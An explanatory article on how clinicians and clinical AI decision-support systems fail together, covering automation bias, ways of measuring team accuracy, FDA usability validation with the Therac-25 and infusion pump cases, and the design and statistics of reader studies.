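# Validating, training and monitoring clinicians who work with AI

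## How clinicians and automated systems fail together

Clinicians now make many decisions with clinical decision support, which is software that interprets a patient's data and provides alerts, recommendations or risk estimates. It can mark suspicious regions on a mammogram, warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, or propose a diagnosis in answer to a typed question. The clinician usually makes the final decision, so safety depends on the clinician noticing when the software is wrong. Healthcare has developed three ways to make that more likely: testing clinicians and software together before routine use, training clinicians, and monitoring both during use.

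AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as the final filter for the system's output, but adds that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. One known failure is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation, and others later documented it in clinical decision support (Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026).

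A clinician and an AI system that together produce one clinical decision form a human-AI team. The team's accuracy is not the same as the system's standalone performance, which developers measure without a user. Most published studies report that the AI helps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies from 2015 to October 2025 and classes the findings of 121 as positive, but warns that the outcomes are too varied to pool and that many of the studies took place in controlled settings. It also cites an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the team seldom did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Readers of the other 31 can't tell whether the team was more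 or less accurate than the AI alone.

An interaction failure is a wrong decision caused by how the clinician and system work together, rather than by an error of either one alone. In practice, a wrong joint decision counts as an interaction failure if the clinician or the system would have got the case right alone.

### Types of interaction failure

In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice from the system. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives an example. Its nine readers judged the same 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On some scans, the system had marked a harmless variant of the anatomy as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. Moderately experienced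 readers went from 18 of 30 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, the differences between the groups are suggestive at best.

An omission error is a miss that occurs because the system did not flag the finding. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The product missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those cases, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader catches) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations on the missed cancers with the AI, 0.44 a second against 0.47, which fits the idea that readers search less where no prompt appears. The researchers deliberately included many system errors in the test set, 28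 in 60 cases. In AuntMinnie's coverage, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they ask for caution in interpreting the pilot study.

The same ten readers coped fairly well with false alarms. On 14 healthy cases where the product raised a false prompt, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can therefore resist one kind of error but be misled by the other, and a test with only false alarms would not have revealed the problem.

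Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. A probable case comes from an early trial of language models by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and half without. The median score was 92% for the model alone, 76% for physicians with access to it, and 74% for physicians without it. The trial did not measure why access to the model helped so little. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but also that some prompted the model badly, which is a different fault from under-reliance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a meta-analysis in which clinicians with a language model likewise did not consistently outperform the model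 alone.

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond less to alerts after many have proved useless. Hundreds of US hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis from data in the patient record, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a later validation across 38,455 hospitalizations, in which about 88% of the alerts were false and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. The validation did not measure how staff responded, so it shows conditions likely to cause fatigue, but not fatigue itself. Fatigue leads to under-reliance because staff who have stopped answering alerts also ignore the true ones.

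A competent clinician using a good AI system can still do worse in some respects than the clinician alone. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, but specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Whether the radiologists did worse overall with AI depends on the setting. A screening programme examines many healthy women for each cancer, so a drop in false alarms matters more there than in a test set that is half cancers. Testing the software and the radiologists separately would not have revealed either change.

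A clinician's mistaken reasoning can also degrade a language model's advice before the clinician reads it, as Lopez, Everett and colleagues show in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). Clinicians can defer to wrong advice from people as well as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

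### Radiologists given deliberately wrong suggestions

Writers on automation bias in radiology most readily cite *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions wrong.

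| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, correctly graded fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They had rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, Diagnostic Imaging reports in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Deferring makes sense for someone who holds those two beliefs, but these readers had overestimated the system's accuracy, encouraged by its perfect performance on the first ten cases.

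The experiment establishes that radiologists at all levels are susceptible, but it does not give the size of the effect in routine screening. The system was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of products in clinical use. It is hard to say which way the error rate distorts the result. Frequent mistakes may have made some readers suspicious, which would shrink the effect. In practice, mistakes are rarer, and AHRQ notes that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly, which would enlarge it. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the 60-point fall in the table is measured from results with right advice, not from what these radiologists would have achieved alone.

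### Team accuracy

The two columns of that table are two of the three quantities that determine how often a team is right:

**team accuracy = a × r1 + (1 − a) × r2**

Here, a is the system's accuracy, r1 is the team's accuracy on cases where the system is right, and r2 is the team's accuracy on cases where the system is wrong. Commission and omission errors lower r2, and under-reliance lowers r1.

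Suppose a clinician decides 82% of cases correctly without help. With the system, the clinician is correct in 95% of the cases the system gets right (r1 = 0.95) and 20% of the cases it gets wrong (r2 = 0.20). These values are illustrative, though r2 is close to what Dratsch and colleagues measured in inexperienced readers. If the system is right 90% of the time, the team's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875, which is better than the clinician alone. If the system is right 70% of the time, the team's accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725, and the clinician would do better without the system. The team matches the clinician alone when the system's accuracy is (0.82 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 0.83.

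At a = 0.90, the team does better than the clinician alone but scores 2.5 points below the system alone. At a = 0.70, it does better than the system but scores 9.5 points below the clinician. When a is between 0.80 and roughly 0.83, the team does worse than either would alone.

The formula also shows how a remedy can lower team accuracy. At a = 0.90, r1 has nine times the weight of r2. Suppose a warning makes clinicians more sceptical, so that r2 doubles to 0.40 while r1 falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Team accuracy then falls from 0.875 to 0.85, even though clinicians catch twice as many of the system's mistakes. If the system were right only 70% of the time, the same warning would raise team accuracy from 0.725 to 0.75.

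Measured values can be much worse than the illustrative ones. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians who used a decision support system diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when it was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would diagnose only 62.5% of cases correctly even if the system were always right, so most of the room for improvement is in how clinicians use correct advice.

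The formula counts every error equally, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are not equally bad. It also treats r1 and r2 as fixed, although they change with the user's experience, the difficulty of the cases and how much the user has come to trust the system. A low r2 may partly reflect hard cases that the clinician would have got wrong anyway. This can be checked by measuring unaided accuracy on the same cases, as Taib and colleagues did when they found 71% against 39%.

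Researchers often do not report separate results for when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review of 45 studies out of 5,850 screened (Vanderbilt University, 2026), found only 13 that did. In those studies, wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance, and experts and more self-confident users were less inclined to follow it.

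### Counting automation bias

When a clinician gives the same wrong answer as an automated system, that is weak evidence that the advice caused the error, because the clinician might have made the same mistake unaided. A stricter method is to record the clinician's judgement before and after the advice, and count the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement, called accepted negative consultations.

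*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeated the task with AI after a break of at least two weeks. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%, which the paper compares with the 6% to 11% that an older review by Goddard and colleagues found across several specialties. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who judge the same image twice sometimes change their answer without any advice. The method also misses clinicians who were wrong at first and would have reconsidered if the system had not agreed with them.

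Other researchers count more loosely and get larger numbers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, with no first judgement for comparison. In a Milan experiment that AuntMinnieEurope describes in *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice, and the investigators secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, Human-AI Coevolution reports automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases. The rate over all cases would be far lower because most of the advice was unaltered.

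Another option is to report the net change in accuracy. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. This measure puts benefit and harm on the same scale, but within each figure, changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

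When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice pulls it. Rosbach and colleagues explain the usual index, the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, but general practitioners in one study of cancer risk gave an AI system's advice a weight of 0.54. The weight shows how much the advice influenced the user, not whether it deserved to, so a high weight is a fault only when the system is less accurate than the user assumes.

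Reviews do not yield a single prevalence because there are so many ways of counting. The best-known pooled figure is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Ethical Psychology (2026), a blog, attributes it to Goddard's review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and other fields, whereas Rosbach and colleagues credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. Either way, the figure predates the current generation of systems. Recent experiments support the more modest claim that wrong advice reverses a correct judgement in a minority of cases, a proportion that depends heavily on the task, the user's experience and the denominator.

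### Three responses

Team validation measures the decisions that users make with the system before it enters routine use. For imaging products, this is often a reader study, in which several clinicians judge the same set of cases with and without the system. Manufacturers also test for use errors, which are user actions or inactions that lead to a result the manufacturer did not intend and the user did not expect. Both kinds of test rely on people behaving much as they will in the clinic, where they are interrupted and system errors are rarer. The tests take place while the manufacturer can still change the design and the hospital can decline to buy. US regulators have endorsed the general idea, and Strong and colleagues point to a Food and Drug Administration guiding principle on the performance of the human-AI team.

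Training assumes that users fail because they lack knowledge or skill, and that a clinician who understands how a system errs can recognise an error in a particular case. It leaves the system unchanged and usually takes place before first use or soon after. To succeed, it has to raise r2 without an offsetting loss in r1, so it must teach clinicians to tell wrong advice from right, not just to be suspicious. Knowing about AI may not be enough for that. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

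Monitoring is needed because a team that was safe at the start may not stay safe. Patients, software and users all change, which can invalidate earlier test results. Clinicians, for example, may lose some of their unaided skill. Hospitals can track the override rate (the share of recommendations that users reject) or seed the normal workflow with cases whose answers are known. Manufacturers collect safety and performance data after sale, and either party can repeat the original validation on a schedule. Individual clinicians cannot do this work themselves because, as Sánchez observes of the sepsis model, they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a system's reliability across a population. Monitoring examines real decisions under real conditions, but it detects a failing team only after that team has treated patients.

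## Testing whether users can operate a device safely

Usability validation is the oldest way of testing a device and its user together. The manufacturer watches people like the device's future users work with the finished product in a realistic setting, and looks for use errors that could cause serious harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out the method in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which is non-binding guidance. The international standard IEC 62366-1 covers the same subject under the name usability engineering, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026 to align its definitions with current standards. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the core expectations stayed the same.

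### From task list to final test

The manufacturer first describes who will use the device, where, and through what interface. The interface is everything the user sees, hears or touches, including alarms, labels and training. The setting matters because noise on a ward can drown out an alarm, and users can easily pick up the wrong device in a room with several models of it.

Analysts then break using the device into tasks. For a hand-held blood glucose meter, the FDA lists seven: insert the test strip, lance a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the value, interpret it, and decide what to do next. For each task, the analysts ask what the user could get wrong and what harm would follow. A task is critical if doing it wrong or not doing it could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. The FDA sorts tasks by how severe the harm could be because the probability of a use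 error is very hard to estimate, and many errors surprise even the analysts.

Formative tests come next, while the design is still easy to change. Participants try out mock-ups or prototypes and may say aloud what they are thinking. In *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, Israelski, writing as human factors director at the drug company AbbVie, considers five to eight participants per user group enough at this stage. The manufacturer fixes the problems the tests reveal and tests again. The FDA prefers changing the design to adding warnings or training, partly because users forget what they have learned.

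The final test has stricter rules. Participants must represent the real users, which normally rules out the manufacturer's own employees, and they must perform every critical task on the final design. They may not think aloud, because real users don't work that way. They get only the training that real users would get, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes a day or longer, so that they have time to forget some of it. If dim light, competing alarms or interruptions could affect use, the FDA wants the test to include them.

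Observers record use errors and close calls, in which the participant makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. The interview that follows can't replace observation, since people often fail to notice their own errors, but it can reveal confusion in participants who got everything right.

Finally, the manufacturer judges the remaining risk. If a serious error persists, the manufacturer has to show that no practical change would reduce the risk further and that the benefits of the device outweigh it. A promise to add training or rewrite the instructions does not count without data showing that it works, and neither does a promise to fix the fault in the next version. The FDA would accept the remaining risk in one of its hypothetical examples, in which several users of a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe although they have read the warning and know the risk of infection. They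 say "that's just not how I do it," and a new interface would be unlikely to change their habit.

### What 15 participants can reveal

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Nurses and patients who use the same device at home would count as two groups, so the recommended minimum would be 30. The agency was already asking for 15 per group in 2009, before it issued the guidance, according to Citeline's *Human Factors*.

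Suppose that a problem with the interface affects a share p of users. The chance that one participant does not run into it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n participants does is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

**chance of seeing the problem at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

With 15 participants, a problem that affects 10% of users appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^15, or 0.79. A problem that affects 1% of users appears with probability 0.14. Israelski gives the values for other group sizes:

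| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 50 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

A manufacturer that wanted a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of users would need 299 participants. A test with no errors is also limited evidence that a device is safe. By the same formula, if 18% of users were prone to an error, a test with 15 participants would still miss it about one time in 20.

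The FDA bases its case for 15 participants on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience tried out a program. Random samples of 15 from that group found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. These percentages cover only known problems, so they don't show that a sample of 15 does far better than the table indicates. If the known problems were only those the 60 participants ran into, most of the rare ones would be missing, because a problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of not turning up among 60 people. The experiment also tested only one program, and problems may be harder to find in other interfaces.

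The FDA does not claim that 15 participants is a statistically correct sample size. It points out that the usual estimates assume a fixed, known probability of encountering each problem, and no manufacturer knows that probability before the test. The agency also treats the test as a qualitative way to find out which part of the interface led to an error and why, so even one error on a critical task needs an explanation, however many participants did the task correctly.

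Israelski describes manufacturers that set numerical targets, such as having 90% of first-time users program an intravenous pump in under five minutes. Some claimed to have beaten the target but did not explain the failures. He estimates that a study with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants, but that testing and thoroughly interviewing 45 to 90 has a decent chance of exposing critical errors. Interviews improve the odds because participants can report a confusing screen even if they made no mistake on it. They help less with errors that depend on an unusual sequence of events, because participants who never encountered the sequence cannot report them.

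### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six people massive overdoses, as Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices*. The accidents involved a software fault, but the way operators had learned to work with the machine made at least one accident worse.

The operator typed the prescription at a terminal outside the treatment room. When something went wrong, the screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a less serious stop, called a treatment pause, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. *The Operator Interface*, an account of the terminal by Leveson and Turner, mentions a clinic where a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on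 some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents showed alert fatigue. She testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her training had also encouraged her to trust the machine, because her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs a radiation overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron beam, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" to resume treatment, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had already received a massive overdose and was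 trying to get off the table when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later.

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the malfunction. The hospital put it back into service, and in April the same operator made the same correction on another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through the sequence with her until they found that the overdose occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as a practised operator does. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough, and AECL reproduced the fault only after he explained that speed mattered.

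The engineers investigating the first accident had evidently not tested editing at that speed. It is harder to establish how thoroughly AECL had tested the machine before selling it. Leveson notes that there was never an official investigation, so only partial information exists about how the company developed the software and controlled its quality.

A modern usability test would probably have exposed the unexplained codes, because testers could have asked participants what "Malfunction 54" meant and what to do about it. It could easily have missed the fault itself. Fifteen people new to the machine would have typed slowly, and the formula does not help when p is close to zero among participants but much higher among experienced staff. A session of a few hours also cannot recreate months of harmless malfunctions, so participants would not yet have learned to ignore the warnings. The FDA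 recognises this hazard in a hypothetical example, where a user ignores a genuine overheating warning after repeated false alarms, and it suggests reducing the false alarms as one remedy.

Different users can also find different faults. The older Therac-20 contained the same bug, and at a radiotherapy school in Chicago its fuses and breakers tripped whenever new students arrived. Leveson and Turner report that a physicist there traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. No patient was at risk because independent circuits kept the beam off. The 1987 corrections to the Therac-25 included a similar safeguard, a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one unsafe pulse, which Leveson and Turner describe as protection against both software errors and hardware failures.

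### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid at a rate that someone programs, so a slip at the controls can cause a wrong dose. The FDA illustrates testing and redesign with a hypothetical infusion set. Three participants start to purge the line before disconnecting it from the patient. Observers can't tell why until the interviews, when the three explain that the purge options on the screen confused them. Two others who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake again.

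The example shows why the interviews matter, but the error-free retest doesn't show that the new screen eliminated the error. Suppose 3 of 15 participants made the error at first, an observed rate of 20%, and the new screen cut the true rate to 5%. A second group of 15 would still have a 46% chance of making no errors, so the manufacturer could not tell this partial improvement from a complete fix. Finding out whether patients come to less harm would also require data from hospitals.

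Pumps also illustrate when the FDA requires a new test for a changed device. At a public briefing in July 2026 on *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff compared two changes to an implantable pump. A larger drug reservoir does not change the programming, so the manufacturer only has to explain why no critical task is affected. Replacing the monochrome display with a colour touchscreen requires a full validation test, because it alters critical tasks on a complex device with known use errors.

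A pump that adjusts the dose by itself would change the job again. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes a hypothetical autonomous insulin pump in intensive care. The nurse still has to load the syringe, but also has to supervise the pump and recognise when its decisions no longer suit the patient. In one scenario, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual, and the pump fails to detect this. Because the pump has managed such patients well before, the nurse may trust it and leave the patient on the wrong dose, even while operating every control correctly.

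### Correct operation and correct decisions

For a button or an alarm, the manufacturer can usually specify the right action in advance, such as pressing "Start", entering the weight in kilograms, or answering the alarm, and an observer can see whether the user does it. But the right response to diagnostic advice depends on whether the advice is correct, which the user does not know. An observer who sees a clinician accept a suggestion can't tell from the action alone whether the clinician responded correctly.

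The FDA's definition of a use error covers only behaviour that differs from what the manufacturer expected. An endoscopist might see a false mark from lesion-detection software and remove harmless tissue. If the manufacturer expected users to look at each mark and then decide, the endoscopist did as expected, so the removal is arguably not a use error, even though it is a commission error.

A manufacturer could close this gap by making "reject a false mark" a critical task, which the FDA's definition of a critical task does not prevent. The test would then need cases in which the software is wrong. If the error rate on these cases were 50%, slightly below that of the very experienced radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues misled, a test with only five participants and one such case each would have a 97% chance of revealing the problem.

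Deciding what to do about such errors is harder. A redesigned screen may reduce them but is unlikely to eliminate them, so the manufacturer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. That argument depends on the three quantities in the formula for team accuracy. A reader study can measure these quantities, but a test built to find the causes of errors, without measuring their frequency, does not.

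The FDA also allows manufacturers to test knowledge that observers can't see in a user's actions. After the practical tasks, the manufacturer can ask participants open questions, such as when they should not use the device. For AI software, these questions would show whether a clinician knows that the software tends to miss small lesions, but not whether the clinician would find one that the software hadn't marked.

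### The laboratory criticism and the regulators' answer

Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025), in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, object that IEC 62366-1 and related rules focus on laboratory testing, which has less of the time pressure and distraction of clinical work. They add that most of these rules' principles predate medical AI and do not address software that influences how clinicians make decisions. Their example is a Google Health study of software that screened for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. The software rejected many images that human readers could have used, and staff workload and patients' waiting times rose. A test with good images in a quiet room would probably not have revealed these problems.

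As a remedy, Wekenborg and colleagues propose studying clinicians at work, using smartwatches that track signs of strain, short questionnaires during use, and structured observation. This approach still needs testing in the field. It also mainly measures experience, including stress and trust, and a calm clinician who trusts the system may still be wrong. They regard accuracy and speed as easier to carry over from laboratory to clinic, which may be optimistic where nobody learns the correct diagnosis until much later.

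In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to test a device under conditions of actual use when simulation is inadequate. For example, results for a home dialysis machine tested in a conference room may not hold in a patient's house. The manufacturer should first run a simulated test to make sure that the device is safe enough to try. It can also collect usability data during a clinical study, but the FDA warns that participants usually receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. Actual-use testing therefore takes place in a real setting, but users may not behave as they ordinarily would, and it remains the exception.

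The May 2026 guidance instead covers what manufacturers must send to the FDA. Under the 2022 draft, manufacturers had to submit validation data whenever a critical task was new or altered. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* that they may now also consider the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing safeguards when deciding whether to submit these data. She expects reviewers to keep asking for results in many cases, and inspectors may look more closely at what manufacturers hold on file. At the July briefing, FDA staff declined to give a fixed definition of a complex interface, partly because features such as AI keep changing what counts as complex.

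In one example at that briefing, a manufacturer improves the algorithm of its AI software for detecting gastrointestinal lesions but leaves the interface unchanged. The manufacturer must still submit the new algorithm to the FDA, but for human factors it needs to provide only a conclusion and a short summary. That is reasonable if the question is whether users can still operate the software. But the new algorithm may miss different lesions or raise more false marks, and the mammography readers tested by Taib and colleagues coped much better with false prompts than with missed cancers. The accuracy of clinician and software together could therefore rise or fall even though the interface is the same.

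## Testing the decisions clinicians make with AI

A usability test can show that clinicians know how to use a product that marks lesions, but not whether they find more lesions with it. Team validation tests this by counting their right and wrong decisions. Developers usually start by testing the product alone on stored cases, which can't show how often users follow right advice or catch wrong advice.

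Regulators accept that clinicians and AI should be assessed as a team. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK regulator MHRA agreed ten principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under the seventh, in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), manufacturers should assess how well the user and the model perform together, not only how well the model performs alone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) later issued its own version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), which adds that the assessment should take place in the context of the intended workflow and consider users' skills, their understanding of the system's limits and the potential for overreliance. IMDRF describes its principles as a call to action. Neither set of principles specifies how many users to test, how many AI errors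 to include or how accurate a team has to be.

### How many authorised devices have such evidence

Few manufacturers report testing clinicians and AI as a team. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, read the public summaries of 717 radiology devices that the FDA authorised up to June 2024. The summaries for only 56 devices (8%) described a test with a human operator, and those for 33 (5%) described a prospective test. The true numbers may be higher, because some summaries are less complete than others. But a test with an operator may not compare that operator's decisions with and without the AI, so fewer than 56 devices may have the evidence that the seventh principle calls for.

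The main reason seems to be how the devices reach the market. About 97% of the AI devices in the review went through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nobody tested the older product with users, the newer one can be cleared without that testing too.

Later counts cover more devices but measure something different. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or readmission. They found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed trials that began after authorisation.

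### How a reader study works

To test whether radiologists read mammograms better with its product, a manufacturer first needs cases that were not used to train the software, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or follow-up. A random sample from a screening programme would contain about seven cancers per thousand women, too few to measure sensitivity, so investigators add cancers until they make up perhaps half of the set. If investigators choose cancers that radiologists once missed and the software can find, the study will overstate the software's benefit, so they should fix the selection rule before anyone sees the software's output.

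The clinicians in a study should resemble the product's eventual users. Dratsch and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, so a study with only specialists could make a product look safer than it will be in a general hospital.

The investigators then decide in what order the readers work with and without AI. In a sequential study, the reader judges a case, records the answer, sees the AI's output and may revise. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical arrangement. This design needs only one session and shows exactly which answers the AI changed. However, readers who know they will see the AI's output may search less carefully the first time, and the result may not apply to a product that displays its marks from the start.

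In a crossover study, each reader judges every case twice, in separate sessions, once with AI and once without. Ideally, half of the readers start with AI and half without. If everyone starts without it, any improvement from practice counts as a benefit of the AI. This flaw matters less when readers do worse with AI, because practice should have helped them in that session. In the study by Taib and colleagues, all the readers began unaided, so practice can't explain why, with AI, they caught fewer of the cancers that the product had missed.

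The break between sessions, called the washout, has to be long enough for readers to forget the cases, or their answers will partly reflect what they remember. Rosbach and colleagues left at least two weeks and Taib and colleagues six. Shuffling the cases also helps, although a reader may remember a striking image for longer than any practical washout.

A third design assigns each clinician to only one condition, so memory of cases from the other condition cannot affect their decisions. The two groups may differ in skill, so this design generally needs more participants.

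### Readers and cases are both samples

If ten radiologists each read 240 mammograms with and without AI, the study yields 2,400 comparisons. These are not independent, because they come from only ten radiologists and 240 patients. One radiologist may benefit from AI far more than another, and all ten will easily find an obvious tumour. The manufacturer wants to know what will happen with other radiologists and patients, so the analysis has to treat the ten radiologists and 240 patients as samples from larger groups.

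For the average change in accuracy with AI, the uncertainty has three parts:

**(standard error)² = (reader SD)² / R + (case SD)² / C + (residual SD)² / (R × C)**

R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. The reader SD (standard deviation) describes how much the AI's effect varies between readers, the case SD describes how much it varies between cases, and the residual SD describes the remaining variation.

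As an illustration, the standard deviations might be 5 percentage points for readers, 30 for cases and 40 for the residual. With ten readers and 240 cases, the standard error would be the square root of 2.5 + 3.75 + 0.67, or about 2.6 points. If the readers improved by 4 points on average, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 9, so the AI may not have helped. An analysis that treated the 2,400 comparisons as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 and an interval from 2 to 6, and the AI would appear to have clearly helped.

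Adding readers does not make up for having too few cases. Even with a thousand readers, the standard error in this example would be about 1.9 points, nearly all of it from the choice of cases. This is a particular concern in studies that use written cases, which take a long time to work through. The GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians but only six cases. Its statistical model rightly allowed for differences among physicians and among cases, but six cases still represent very little of medicine.

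### Rare diseases and rare AI errors

A reader study's results can be correct for its own cases and still mislead about the clinic. Suppose a team has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and half of the study's 240 cases are cancers. The team finds 102 of the 120 cancers and wrongly calls 12 of the 120 healthy cases positive, so 102 of its 114 positive calls, or 89%, are correct.

If the same team screens 20,000 women, of whom 0.5% have cancer, it finds 85 of the 100 cancers but also recalls 1,990 of the 19,900 healthy women. Only 85 of the 2,075 women recalled, or 4%, have cancer. A one-point gain in sensitivity would find one more cancer, while a one-point drop in specificity would add 199 false alarms. A trade-off that looks balanced in the reader study can therefore be a poor one in screening.

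This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is doubtful. A clinician who has just seen cancer in every second case will probably be quicker to call the next one suspicious than a clinician who sees it once in 200. Clinicians may also respond to the software differently. Its marks are often cancers in the study but rarely in the clinic, where clinicians may learn to dismiss marks that they would have taken seriously in the study.

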